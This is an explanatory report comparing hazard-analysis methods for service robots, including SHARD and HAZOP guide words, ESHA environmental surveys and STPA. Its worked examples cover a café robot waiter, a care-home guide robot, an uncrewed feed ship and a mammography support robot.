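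One reason was that the team could not judge severity otherwise. Suppose the robot crosses the room too fast, because of a control error or a motor fault, and hits something. A chair would fall over, but a child could be injured seriously enough to justify extra safety features. The deviation is the same in both cases, and the team could not tell from the task model which collision to expect.

The team judged that the guide words exposed a comprehensive range of internal errors. However, the guide words did not help identify what else the robot might meet. The only external features that came up were those already in the task model, so the team worried that foreseeable hazards would go unrecorded. The team also worried that word sets such as SHARD and HAZOP look complete, so a manufacturer could finish a study and wrongly believe it had covered everything.

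The paper's account is not entirely consistent. It reports that only mission-related features came up, but its lessons from the sessions mention a "proliferation of non-mission interactions". The participants probably thought of these interactions themselves when the conversation moved away from the guide words. The paper doesn't list or count them, so it is hard to know how many the method missed and how many of those the team found through discussion.

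### The argument step by step

The team's explanation can be set out as five steps:

1. Early in a project, analysts work from a description of what the robot must do.
2. The designers write that description by asking what the robot's purpose requires, so it names the customer, the bar, the table and the cup.
3. The analysts form each deviation by joining a guide word to something in the description.
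4. Every prompt is therefore about something the designers have already listed.
5. An analyst who records a guide dog must have thought of it without a prompt.

The waiter's task list has 23 tasks at its lowest level, so applying six guide words to each gives 138 combinations. A team could work through all of them without identifying a dog as a hazard.

An analyst who applies the guide word "late" to carrying the drink to the customer might still think of a dog, because a dog lying in the aisle could delay the robot. But the analyst is then explaining why the drink is late. The guide word does not prompt them to ask whether the robot could hurt the dog, or startle it so that its blind owner falls.

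*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (2021), a later study from the same university, reports a similar gap. The robot, a two-armed Baxter, helps a person put on a jacket or a surgical gown. One researcher applied five SHARD words to each step of the robot's program, and a second reviewed the results. The tables include another person in the room as a cause of error. The robot picks up false information about posture from this bystander, plans the wrong movement and may hit the user. But the reviewer found that the analysis did not reflect harm to pets, relatives or other outsiders within the robot's reach.

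The study reports 105 hazards from robot errors, but that figure appears to count every pairing of a step and a guide word, including those marked "no hazard" or "n/a", so it is a poor measure of how thorough the search was. The researchers explain the gap differently, attributing it to the number of situations that can arise in a real home, which engineers would have to work through by hand. Both explanations could be right, but they call for different remedies, because better prompts would help a team that never thinks of the dog but make things worse for one that already has too many cases to examine.

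### Automatic and autonomous systems

One of two broader conclusions that Dogramadzi and colleagues drew from the robot waiter is that non-mission tasks may make up the great majority of what an autonomous robot must be able to do. This is plausible for a café, where serving a drink takes a few steps but the list of possible obstacles has no obvious end. They give no count, and any count would depend on how finely the tasks are divided, since avoiding a child and avoiding a dog could be one task or two.

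The second conclusion distinguishes automatic systems from autonomous ones. An automatic system, such as a factory machine or a driverless railway, performs its mission tasks without human intervention but isn't designed to handle any other interactions. Either its surroundings prevent them, or people supervise the system and deal with them. An autonomous system has no human control or supervision and works in places that nobody has prepared for it, so it must handle non-mission interactions itself. The team's examples are robot waiters and rovers on other planets. The team also treats the difference as a matter of degree, with a system being more autonomous the more of these interactions it handles unaided.

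Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, write that designers often overlook interactions outside the robot's mission, but that supervision or a restricted environment usually makes up for it. This explains why the gap in task-based studies caused little trouble for so long. Harper, who also co-wrote the waiter study, contrasts London's Docklands Light Railway with a modern driverless pod in a set of lecture slides, *Perspectives on Functional Safety Assurance of Construction Robots and their Human-Robot Interaction* (2022). The railway has run without drivers since the 1980s on conventional computers, because its designers eliminated most encounters by controlling the track. Harper considers a systematic safety analysis of such a system "just about" feasible. The pod travels among many more things,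 and it is much harder to show that an analysis of it is complete. A fence around a building site similarly reduces the number of encounters that a machine inside must handle.

The definition is too strict if read literally, because controllers on Earth send instructions to planetary rovers, and café staff can move a chair or switch the robot off. The idea of degrees is more useful because it gives a practical test for whether a task-based study is enough. Analysts can rely on such a study to the extent that a barrier or a supervisor actually deals with everything outside the task. For example, if the design depends on a waiter noticing a toddler in time, the analysts should ask how often the waiter is looking.

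Dogramadzi and colleagues expect the search for non-mission interactions to become the largest part of designing and analysing an autonomous robot, which would make it more expensive to develop than an automatic robot with a human supervisor. They therefore consider the level of automation a crucial decision for a project. A café owner, for example, might do better with a simpler robot supervised by a member of staff.

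### Their reading of earlier robot studies

The team looked for the same gap in other people's work, including the analysis of MIRAS, the robotic walking frame, which can drive itself across a room to a seated patient who calls it. The team concluded from the published results that the MIRAS analysts had considered only normal operation and had recorded no hazards involving anything else that might be in the room.

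The Bristol team based its criticism of MIRAS on *Experience with Model-Based User-Centered Risk Assessment for Service Robots*, a 2010 paper by Guiochet and two colleagues. The method in that paper starts with a hazard analysis of the application without any robot, so the robot's tasks were not its only input. Guiochet's fuller results, published in 2016, include two hazards to people other than the patient. The criticism was therefore too sweeping, although neither hazard involves an animal or a fault in the building.

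Dogramadzi and colleagues made the same criticism of *A Novel HAZOP Study Approach in the RAMS Analysis* (2010), a study of how a therapeutic robot and the disabled child using it would interact. They said the study did not consider hazards outside the predefined tasks.

They were less critical of PHRIENDS, the project on mobile robots with arms, and called its hazard analysis the largest they had found for a personal robot. The analysis covered the failure of each major component, risks associated with human users, and the types and severity of collisions. They did not name any hazard that it missed.

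They suggest that the general neglect arose because developers had tested personal robots only in mock homes, with most real hazards removed, so nobody had needed to survey a real home. This seems right, but a hazard's absence from a published list is weak evidence that a method cannot find it. Authors often print only a sample of the hazards they found, as the Bristol team did, and the analysts may have discussed a hazard and dismissed it.

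### How far the argument holds

The waiter study tested only SHARD, although it extends its warning to HAZOP. HAZOP has two guide words that SHARD lacks, "as well as" and "other than". For the task of approaching a customer, "as well as" could suggest a dog under the table, and "other than" could suggest the robot handing a hot drink to a child. The analyst still has to think of the dog and the child, but the words at least prompt the analyst to look beyond the task. The team might have judged guide words more favourably after a trial with the full HAZOP set.

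The choice of participants may also have mattered. All were the paper's authors, and the paper mentions no café staff. Somebody who had waited tables for a year would probably have mentioned toddlers and wet floors early on, whatever the prompt word. A skilled team can identify hazards well beyond its prompts. But although a manufacturer can show a regulator which prompts its team worked through, it cannot easily show that the team was imaginative.

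In his 2022 slides, Harper describes the older methods as "not impossible, just unhelpful" for looking for hazards throughout an environment. He advises construction firms to use ESHA (the Bristol team's own survey-based method) or an equivalent instead.

The evidence from the robot waiter comes from one team, which spent six sessions on part of one design that nobody built. No second team analysed the same robot, and nobody compared the results with a list of hazards from a real café. The team later proposed ESHA as the remedy, so it had some interest in finding the older methods inadequate. These limits don't affect the logic of the five steps, which a reader can check without trusting the sessions, but they leave open how many hazards a competent team would miss.

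Analysts could also repair the task model. The waiter's designers had already added a task for a missing customer, and they could have added one for passing a child safely. But they would have had to know that the robot might meet a child, and hierarchical task analysis has no step for finding that out. Some newer methods start with the surroundings. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) sets out a risk assessment for mobile robots in which analysts record the type of ground, the space available, the obstacles, the visibility and the robot's features before they identify dangerous phenomena. The Bristol argument is much weaker against a study that begins this way, but "obstacles" is a broad heading, and analysts could still fail to think of the guide dog.

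## How does an environmental survey look for those hazards?

Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA) starts from the robot's surroundings, whereas a SHARD or HAZOP study starts from a task and asks how it could go wrong. ESHA analysts pick something in the surroundings, ask what the robot should do about it, and then ask how that could go wrong. A guide dog goes on the list because dogs come into the café, whether or not any task mentions one.

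To decide what to look for, Dogramadzi and colleagues chose a small set of abstract categories that together should include anything a robot could meet. Nobody could list every object a café might contain, and a single heading such as "obstacles" is too broad.

ESHA was intended to come before a conventional hazard study, which would still deal with failures inside the robot. Caleb-Solly (2022), who worked on later versions of the method, divides the work similarly in a set of slides. HAZOP, SHARD and similar methods cover internal faults, human factors and the mission, and ESHA covers external features, including non-mission hazards.

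### The classification

Analysts first divide the surroundings into background and objects. The background consists of environmental features that belong to the place itself, such as the floor, the walls and the light. An object, such as a chair or a person, has its own identity and state. Analysts then classify objects that move with a purpose as agents, and all others as obstacles or simple objects, including those that move without a purpose, such as a rolling ball.

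Most of the examples below come from a list that a master's student at Bristol compiled in 2012 for a robot that guides elderly residents around a care home. The list does not sort bulky objects by movement or machines by autonomy, so the examples in those rows are illustrations.

| Group | Category | Examples in a care home |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Areas | Bedrooms, corridors, lifts |
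| | Surfaces | Carpet, polished tiles |
| | Terrain features | Walls, automatic doors, full-height mirrors |
| | Ambient conditions | Light, temperature, humidity, leaking gas |
| | Other features | None listed |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Point | Lamps, loudspeakers |
| | Linear | Appliance cables, doorsteps, edges of holes |
| | Surface | Spilt water, food on the floor, trapdoors |
| | Volumetric, immovable | A heavy bookcase |
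| | Volumetric, movable | A small chair |
| | Volumetric, moving | A rolling ball |
| Agents | Automatic systems | A floor cleaner on a fixed route |
| | Autonomous systems and other robots | Another guide robot |
| | Animals | Cats, rabbits, guide dogs |
| | Humans | Residents, cleaners, visitors, children |

The four shapes describe how the robot's sensors perceive an object, which may have little to do with its size. The student listed cookers as point obstacles because they are sources of smell, and vacuum cleaners because they are sources of noise. A robot can also run into a vacuum cleaner, so an analyst would need to list it again as a volumetric obstacle.

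The two machine categories follow the waiter study's distinction between automatic and autonomous systems. Dogramadzi and colleagues call humans sentient and animals non-sentient. This is an odd use of "sentient", which normally means able to feel and would include dogs. For a hazard study, a more practical difference is that most adults, unlike animals, can read warning signs.

The care-home list also gives characteristics of people that could affect an encounter, including attention, eyesight, hearing, native language and walking speed. For children, it adds size and the possibility that they will play with the robot.

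The list includes children, guide dogs and the edges of holes, none of which appeared in the robot waiter's task model. But the student co-wrote the ESHA paper, so the list is weak evidence that a newcomer would think of these items.

### The procedure and the worksheet

Harper summarises the procedure in three steps:

1. Survey the environment for every feature, intended or not, that might require the robot to interact with it.
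2. For each feature, identify the interactions the robot needs, either to perform its mission or simply to survive.
3. Identify the harmful events associated with the feature, the interactions that would avoid them, and the design features the robot needs to carry those out.

Dogramadzi and colleagues provide a checklist of questions and examples for each of the three groups, and a worksheet for the answers. The worksheet has six columns, plus one for a reference number. The example is from a search-and-rescue robot working in a damaged building.

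| Column | What the analyst writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The feature, obstacle or agent | Edge of a vertical drop |
| Interaction details | What the robot should do in normal operation | Avoid the drop |
| Interaction failure type | A keyword for the way this goes wrong | Failure to interact |
| Interaction failure details | What happens in this particular case | The robot drives over the edge |
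| Consequence | The resulting harm | Injury to people below, damage to the robot |
| Safety measures | Ways to reduce the risk | Several kinds of sensor to scan the terrain; hooks at the back that catch the edge |

The same worksheet has two other failure keywords, "too little interaction" and "too much interaction". If the robot should inspect a burning room, too little interaction means stopping before it reaches the room, and too much means driving into the fire. These keywords closely resemble HAZOP's "no", "less" and "more". ESHA therefore still uses guide words for failures, but the analyst applies them after identifying the feature.

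Because of the change of order, an ESHA analyst starts by entering the guide dog in the first column of the worksheet. A SHARD word such as "late" could bring up the dog only as a cause of delay. The ESHA analyst might then write that the robot should keep a metre away and give the dog time to move. Under "too much interaction", the analyst would consider the robot coming closer. The consequence column is for recording who gets hurt, which could include the dog's owner.

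Dogramadzi and colleagues wanted to keep the mission specification from biasing the survey, but they found that analysts still need a general idea of the mission to judge which situations the robot will be in. For example, analysts surveying a café robot can leave out the row for the roof terrace if the robot never leaves the ground floor, but they need to know that it charges overnight while the cleaner is at work.

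### A staircase in a care home

The care-home robot waits at a standby point until a resident calls it. The resident chooses a destination and walks with one hand on top of the robot, which follows a path from a built-in map. Touch sensors show whether the resident is keeping up. The robot's task analysis includes a step for detecting an "irremovable obstacle" on the path, but does not mention stairs.

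The student's worksheet has the following row for a staircase, set out here with one column to a line.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object | Staircase |
| Interaction details | The robot has wheels and cannot climb stairs, so it treats them as a wall |
| Interaction failure type | The robot fails to notice the stairs |
| Interaction failure details | It tries to go forward |
| Consequence | It falls downstairs, hits the user, or damages itself or other property; its wheels spin on the spot and burn someone |

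Treating stairs as a wall makes sense at the bottom, where the steps rise in front of the robot. At the top, a sensor pointed straight ahead would detect only open space, so the robot needs a different sensor there. The care-home list includes "edges of staircases" among the linear obstacles, so a fuller worksheet could have given the top step its own row.

The last column sorts the safety measures into three types, which robot safety standards also use. Inherent measures are passive constraints or built-in properties, such as a weak motor or soft materials. Safeguards are active functions that prevent a hazard, such as a speed controller. Instructions tell users what to do when neither of the other types is available.

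| Type | Measures in the staircase row |
|---|---|
| Inherent design | Safe materials for the wheels; a robot taller than a stair; a care home without stairs; a caution sign on the wall; a baby gate; soft covers on the edges of the stairs |
| Safeguards | An automatic stop; a bumper underneath the robot; a compass sensor to detect a fall; a sensor pointing at the floor; sensors that scan the terrain |
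| Instructions | Training users to know that the robot cannot climb stairs |

Some of these entries are doubtful. A caution sign warns people, so it belongs with the instructions. A baby gate is passive but is part of the building, and it works only if staff keep it closed. A compass measures heading, so a tilt sensor would detect a fall better, but by the time it does, the robot has already gone over the edge. The sensor pointing at the floor is probably the most useful measure on the list because it can stop the robot before it reaches the first step.

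The row also leaves out what seems the most serious consequence, that a resident with a hand on the robot could follow it over the top step. The worksheet lists the robot hitting the user but not the user falling with it. A care worker would probably have mentioned the fall straight away. Dogramadzi and colleagues acknowledge that an expert might challenge some of the student's assumptions, and they recommend including people who know the setting. They also say that the list came from brainstorming and that a commercial product would need a survey of a real care home.

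Even so, the row produced several usable design requirements from an object that the task analysis had not named.

### Covering every category

The completeness claim for ESHA covers its categories, not individual hazards. People who know the site should supply the instances in each category. The team wanted a manufacturer to be able to show that it had looked systematically for every reasonably foreseeable hazard, without relying on the talent of its analysts.

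The claim depends on each division being logically closed, which means that nothing can fall outside it.

| Division | Closed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Background or object | Yes | Anything without its own identity counts as background |
| Objects with or without purpose | Yes | An object either has a purpose or lacks one |
| Background into areas, surfaces, terrain features and ambient conditions | No | Other kinds of feature are possible, so the scheme adds "other" |
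| Obstacles into point, line, surface and volume | Yes | These are the only possible numbers of dimensions, from zero to three |
| Volumetric obstacles into immovable, movable and moving | Yes | An obstacle either moves or stays still, and a stationary one either can or cannot be moved |
| Agents into automatic systems, autonomous systems, animals and humans | Yes, on the team's definitions | An agent is a machine or a living thing, and the definitions split each of these in two |

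The "other" category makes the third division logically complete, but Dogramadzi and colleagues say that it offers no positive guidance and serves only as a reminder to look for exceptions. The care-home list has no row for it.

The original scheme also separates moving obstacles from still ones only if they have volume. A dog's lead is a moving line that could catch in a robot's wheels, but no category prompts an analyst to look for one. Harper's 2022 version fixes this by classifying shape and motion separately. Its four shapes and three kinds of motion (none, purposeless and purposeful) give 12 combinations, including moving lines.

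A more serious weakness is that the argument covers the environment only as the robot perceives it, and objects that the sensors miss are likely to be among the most dangerous. A laser scanner, for example, may not detect a clean glass door as any shape. A human surveyor can see the door and write it down, as the student did with full-height windows and mirrors, but the four-shape argument does not guarantee that they will.

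#### Closed categories and useful ones

A logically complete list of categories is easy to produce, but its completeness doesn't show that it will lead analysts to the specific things in each category. For example, "dogs" and "things other than dogs" cover everything in a café, but they wouldn't make it easier for anyone to find a wet floor or a toddler.

A category is more useful when it brings real things to mind. Most people who read "animals" will soon think of a dog. "Linear obstacle" probably works less well for a café manager, who is not used to sorting furniture by dimension. "Things customers bring with them" is not part of any closed scheme, but it quickly suggests prams, crutches, suitcases and guide dogs. A sensible survey would use both kinds of heading, the closed ones to check for gaps and the familiar ones to find instances.

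Dogramadzi and colleagues accept much of this. They call their choice of categories arbitrary, though guided by an understanding of the problem, and say that experience must show whether it helps. Their test was whether analysts would complain that the guide words were hard to apply or stopped them from thinking clearly. This measures convenience, and analysts can find the guide words easy to use while overlooking the same hazard under each of them.

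Surveyors who visit the site rely less on imagination, because they can record a loose floor tile without having thought of it beforehand. But a single visit shows only what is there at the time. If a customer with a guide dog comes in once a month, a surveyor who spends one random day in the café has roughly a one in thirty chance of seeing the dog. Someone who has worked there for a year would have seen it about twelve times, so it matters a great deal who supplies the instances.

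### Hazards that need two features at once

An ESHA worksheet has one object in each row, so an analyst could judge each row safe and still miss an accident that requires two objects. The café robot in the SHARD example normally stops in 0.25 metres, so it can avoid a child who steps out 0.6 metres ahead. In another row, a wet floor lengthens the stopping distance to 1 metre, which may be acceptable if the robot only has to stop at a table it can detect from far away. If the child steps out while the floor is wet, the robot hits the child.

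The obvious remedy is to examine every pair of features, but *n* features form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of features.

| Features | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 82,160 |

Forty features form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. A team that discussed each pair for five minutes would need 65 hours, and most of the discussions would be pointless. The care-home list has more than 70 entries, which form over 2,400 pairs.

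Analysts can cut the number by choosing which groups to combine. Suppose the 40 features are 10 background features, 20 obstacles and 10 agents. Combining only background features with agents gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs, including the wet floor and the child. But it leaves out a child chasing a dog, since both are agents, and a toy lying on the edge of a step. With any such rule, analysts are again judging in advance where the danger lies.

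Dogramadzi and colleagues consider ESHA adequate for fairly simple robots that perform a few tasks in predictable places. They expect that, with more tasks and environments, finding every interaction by hand will become too expensive, and designers will no longer be able to credibly claim to have found them all.

Their proposed solution, an idea for future research, is for the robot to continue the analysis while in use. It would detect unfamiliar features, investigate them and develop suitable safety functions, perhaps starting from ESHA categories stored in its software. This would create a new hazard, because the robot would have to approach or touch an unfamiliar object before knowing whether that is safe.

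### Grounding the categories in an ontology

Seven years after the original paper, Harper and Caleb-Solly accepted that nobody had derived the ESHA guide words from first principles, and that the set "lacks any objective proof of completeness". They proposed to rebuild it on a formal ontology, which is a defined system of categories with rules about what belongs in each and how the categories relate.

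The team originally reasoned that an open environment has no boundary from which to derive a complete description. The only boundary available was the robot's own, so they classified whatever reached its sensors, mainly by vision, whereas an ontology would classify the things themselves.

Harper and Caleb-Solly set several requirements for it:

- It must describe parts and wholes, boundaries, situations and events, and agency and causation.
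- It must include universals as well as particulars. A particular is an individual thing, such as one wet floor, while a universal is a property or kind that many things share, such as slipperiness. Safety properties are universals, so an ontology that denies that universals exist could supply only part of the system.
- Its categories must be complete, so that nothing falls outside them, and disjoint, so that nothing falls into two.

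It helps if categories don't overlap. The care-home list, for example, has water on the floor under both ambient conditions and surface obstacles. This duplication is harmless in a short list, but it wastes time in a long one, and two analysts might give the same puddle different safety measures.

They compared four systems in most detail: John Sowa's ontology for knowledge representation, Basic Formal Ontology, the philosopher Eddy Zemach's "Four Ontologies", and the Unified Foundational Ontology (UFO), which Giancarlo Guizzardi introduced in 2005.

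| System | Strength | Problem for ESHA |
|---|---|---|
| Sowa's | Combines several useful philosophical ideas | Some categories are both physical and abstract, so they inherit contradictory definitions |
| Basic Formal Ontology | Consistent and formally specified | Includes only particulars, and has a less developed account of parts and wholes |
| Zemach's | Divides particulars completely and without overlap | Has no place for universals |
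| UFO | Has the most useful features, including extensions for events, causation and agency | Its main division of individuals is incomplete |

Harper and Caleb-Solly chose UFO because it met more of their needs than the alternatives and they thought they could repair its gaps. UFO divides individuals into endurants, which persist through time as a chair does, and perdurants, which unfold over time as a journey does. They found that this division was not logically complete, so they proposed adding two types from Zemach's system, which classifies entities by whether they have limits in space and whether they have limits in time. These two yes-or-no questions have four possible combinations of answers, so every entity fits one of Zemach's four types.

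Harper and Caleb-Solly also wanted to add fiat boundaries, which exist because people recognise them and not because of any physical barrier. Examples include the centre line of a road and an open doorway between two rooms. People and robots may behave differently on either side, so a survey that recorded only physical objects could miss where an encounter changes. They did not yet know whether they could combine all their additions consistently.

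#### Where incompleteness returns

The planned ontology has three layers. The foundational layer contains the most general types, such as objects and events. The domain layer contains concepts for a field such as road traffic, and the application layer contains those for a particular kind of system, such as assistive robots.

Harper and Caleb-Solly expect to be able to complete the foundational layer, although they call this an informal judgement. They expect incompleteness to "creep in" from the domain layer onwards, where abstract types have to describe real places. Their example is the set of all roads that someone could build from junctions, straight sections and bends. Listing all three types of piece doesn't make it practical to list every road, because even a road of ten pieces has 3^10 = 59,049 possible sequences, without counting differences in width, slope or surface.

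They argue that the ontology would still be useful because analysts would know where their knowledge was incomplete and could allow for it. For example, an engineer who knows that the catalogue of junctions is open-ended can make the vehicle slow down at an unfamiliar one. But this works only for gaps that the ontology reveals. An analyst who lists cats and dogs under "animals" and considers the category complete will not notice that rabbits are missing.

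The ontology would make the completeness argument more rigorous for the most abstract categories, such as "endurant", where completeness matters least. Robots collide with particular things, such as a dog, and these belong to the layers that Harper and Caleb-Solly expect to remain incomplete. The most abstract categories are also likely to be the worst prompts, since a care worker may think of several hazards on hearing "visitors" but none on hearing "perdurants". A formal ontology could make surveys more consistent and help software check them, but it seems unlikely to help people find many hazards that a good survey would miss.

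### A survey for an autonomous ship

According to University of York's *Assistive robots in healthcare*, the Bristol researchers continued to promote ESHA with a poster in February 2020 on combining it with task analysis, and a tutorial at the European Robotics Forum in Málaga in March. Harper and Caleb-Solly also began using ESHA to design test scenarios for driverless vehicles.

A separate group (Bolbot, Theotokatos and Wennersberg, 2022) adapted the method for ships in *A method to identify and rank objects and hazardous interactions*. They called their version ESHA-Mar and applied it to a proposed 75-metre uncrewed vessel that would deliver feed to fish farms off Norway. Designers can already get traffic records from the Automatic Identification System, through which ships broadcast their position, speed and course. But a list based on these records would leave out small leisure boats,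 which do not have to carry a transponder, and ships that switch theirs off.

Bolbot and colleagues kept the division into environmental features, objects and agents but changed most of the categories beneath it. They sorted objects by location (on the water, beneath it, above it or on shore) instead of by shape. To the environmental features they added connectivity, which might have gone under "other" in the original scheme. They divided agents into ships, humans and animals, which doesn't cover every agent. A delivery drone moves with a purpose but is none of the three, although an analyst might still find it by looking for objects above the water.

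They then turned the categories into questions for the ship's operator, such as what types of ship are in the area, how fast they go and how many people they carry. A sailor can answer these much more easily than a question about linear obstacles. The resulting list included kayaks, divers, fishing nets, floating timber and military ships. It also led to less obvious scenarios, such as a plastic bag blowing in front of a camera.

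Even when someone asked about a category, the result still depended on what the person answering knew. For example, the operator's representative said there were no sensitive marine mammals in the area. This may be right for that stretch of water, but seals and porpoises live along much of the Norwegian coast, and a marine biologist might have answered differently. Bolbot and colleagues acknowledge this subjectivity and recommend consulting more operators.

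#### Ranking the encounters

Bolbot and colleagues also added a ranking so that designers could decide which encounters to deal with first. They scored each item from 1 to 5 for how often the ship would meet it, and from 1 to 5 for its worst consequence. Each extra point represents roughly ten times as many encounters or ten times as much damage. Because both scales are logarithmic, adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying frequency by severity.

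High-speed craft scored 4 for frequency, with about ten encounters on a summer voyage, and 5 for severity, because a collision could capsize them. Sailing boats and fishing vessels also had a total of 9, the highest in the study. People in the water had a total of only 5, because the operator expected very few in such cold water.

Bolbot and colleagues point out that the total does not measure accident risk, because it counts encounters rather than collisions. It is a reasonable way to allocate design effort, but it gives low priority to rare encounters, which include many non-mission hazards. If a designer started at the top of the list and ran out of money, the ship would be good at avoiding yachts, but little work would have gone into detecting swimmers.

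Like the original method, ESHA-Mar has difficulty with combinations. Bolbot and colleagues say that dividing the environment into parts leaves out more complex situations, such as an encounter with several ships. A turn that would be correct for avoiding a lone fishing boat may be disastrous if a ferry is passing on the other side. Bolbot and colleagues also did not examine the more complex interactions between people and the ship in detail. They suggest using the list of items as an input to other methods, including Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines how a control action can become unsafe in a particular context.

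## Does analysing control actions find these hazards too?

In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an analyst lists the commands that people and computers give inside a system, such as "move forward" or "stop", and looks for circumstances in which giving or failing to give each one would be dangerous. Those circumstances can include anything near the robot, so the analyst could in principle find the guide dog that a study of tasks leaves out.

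The method is based on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed. STAMP attributes accidents to inadequate control of a system, of which a broken part is only one possible cause. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of hire cars on Washington State ferries. A hire company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, which is how cars travel on a ferry. The devices worked as designed and disabled the cars, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The crossing was also a non-mission interaction, because it was unrelated to the device's job of stopping thieves.

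### The four steps

The analyst first agrees with the people concerned which losses to prevent, such as injury, damage or a failed mission, and then identifies the hazards. For STPA, Leveson and Thomas define a hazard more narrowly than most engineers do, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment and that the designers have some control over. A robot driving too close to the edge of a hole in the floor is therefore a hazard, but the hole itself is not. Leveson and Thomas recommend a short list, usually of no more than seven to ten hazards. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint, for example that the robot must keep a safe distance from drops.

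In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram with each controller above whatever it controls. Downward arrows are commands and upward arrows are feedback. A controller can be a person or a computer. Each has a control algorithm, meaning its rules for deciding, and a process model, meaning the information about the system and its surroundings that it uses to decide. Leveson and Thomas say that the diagram does not typically capture physical relationships, such as how close two things are.

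The third step is to examine each command for four kinds of unsafe control action:

- the controller does not give the command, and this leads to a hazard;
- the controller gives the command, and this leads to a hazard;
- the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the command stops too soon or lasts too long.

A full entry includes the controller, the kind of error, the command, the context and the hazard that could follow. The context is essential because designers would never include a command that was unsafe in every context.

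Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could occur. The controller may be broken, its algorithm may be flawed, another controller may have sent it a bad command, or its process model may not match reality. Other scenarios cover correct commands that have the wrong effect, as when an aircraft's brakes engage but its wheels slide on a wet runway. The analyst uses the scenarios to write more detailed requirements.

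### "Move forward" with a child behind the tray

Suppose a café robot carries drinks on a tray that blocks part of its camera's view, and a small child is standing where the camera can't see. The loss to prevent is injury. One hazard is that the robot comes too close to a person while moving, and another is that it blocks an escape route. Staff choose the table, a navigation computer sends "move forward" to the wheels, and the camera and wheel sensors send feedback. The analyst might record these unsafe control actions.

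| Kind | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The computer does not give "move forward" while the robot is standing in a fire exit during an evacuation |
| Given | The computer gives "move forward" while a child is in the path |
| Wrong time or order | The computer gives "move forward" before a customer has let go of a cup on the tray |
| Wrong duration | The computer keeps giving "move forward" after a child has stepped into the path |

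To explain the second row, the analyst infers that the computer's process model must record the path as clear. No part has failed, but the tray blocks the camera's view of the path, and the program treats an area it cannot see as empty. The resulting constraint is that the computer must not give "move forward" without a current view of the whole path. The designers could meet this constraint with a second sensor below the tray.

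In SHARD, the tray would be one of many possible secondary causes of a missing stop command. The STPA analyst asks why the computer would have the path recorded as clear when it is not. This narrower question seems more likely to make the analyst think of the tray.

The surroundings enter this example through the context ("while a child is in the path") and the process model ("path clear"). The analyst supplied the child in both places, but could have written "while anything the robot could injure is in the path", which includes a guide dog even if nobody on the team has thought of dogs. A general constraint like this applies to things nobody has listed, which is an advantage over a worksheet with a row for each object.

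However, the general wording does not show that the dog's lead could catch in a wheel, or that a startled dog could pull its owner over while the robot is still at its permitted distance. The loss scenarios also need specific details, because a glass door, a hole in the floor and a child behind a tray can each go undetected for a different reason and need a different remedy.

STPA also handles combinations better than ESHA, the environmental survey. An STPA context can contain several conditions, such as a child ahead and a wet floor. Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake in STPA's last step is to list single causes, such as a failed sensor, because analysts then overlook how causes interact.

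Examining a process model is harder when the controller has learned its behaviour. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. According to *RL-STPA*, the usual steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for a trained neural network. Such a network may have no separate entry for "path clear" that an analyst could check.

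### Supporting patients during a mammogram

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study from York, England, applied both SHARD and STPA to MammoBot. This prototype robot has two arms and supports people with reduced upper-body strength during breast X-rays. A patient has to hold awkward positions for the images, and staff cannot hold her in place because of the radiation. The robot's padded supports go under her arms. Force sensors at its wrists measure how hard it is pushing, and thermal sensors track her posture without recording ordinary camera images.

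#### The process model

The team first drew a diagram of the whole examination. A radiographer on the team described normal practice, and roboticists advised on which steps the robot could safely perform. Representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association, a British charity, explained the difficulties that people with limited mobility might have. The finished diagram has eight main stages:

1. start the system and check it;
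2. identify which image comes next;
3. determine the patient's posture;
4. plan the arms' movement;
5. move the patient into position;
6. make small adjustments;
7. take the X-ray;
8. release the patient.

The decision points between these stages include whether the patient is all right and whether the image needs retaking. The team also wrote 19 initial requirements for the robot.

#### What each method found

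Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts carried out the SHARD analysis by applying five guide words to 18 stages and decision points. From the 90 possible combinations, they recorded 77 deviations and rated 33 of these as high hazards. In one, the robot's arms start moving before anyone has confirmed the patient is ready. In another, the robot fails to recognise a spoken "stop" and keeps moving.

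Stefanakos and colleagues used STPA only for the actions of the radiographer and the patient, because they had already covered technical faults with SHARD. They listed 35 unsafe control actions and rated 19 of them as high hazards. For example, a radiographer might approve a planned movement without checking its safety margins, or a patient might move away before the arms have returned to their resting position. They added seven common errors that could occur at any stage, such as forgetting a step or trusting the automation too much. The radiographer's errors mostly involved timing, attention and interpretation, while the patient's came more often from discomfort, misunderstanding or difficulty communicating.

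The team then revised all 19 requirements and added eight. The table shows which method led to each change.

| | SHARD only | STPA only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing requirements revised | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Requirements added | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The first requirement originally required the robot to respond to the radiographer's commands within a second. In the revised version, the robot must first confirm that start-up is complete, the posture is valid and the patient is ready. One new requirement locks the X-ray until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. These are specific improvements, and several would protect a patient even if every component worked correctly.

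Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards. This is likely, but it follows partly from how they divided the work. They used SHARD to analyse the machine and STPA to analyse the people, so each method was bound to find hazards that the other did not. The study can't show which method finds hazards better, and nobody applied STPA to the robot's own commands. The findings come from a modelled procedure and expert opinion, with no observations of the robot in clinical use.

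#### Hazards outside the examination

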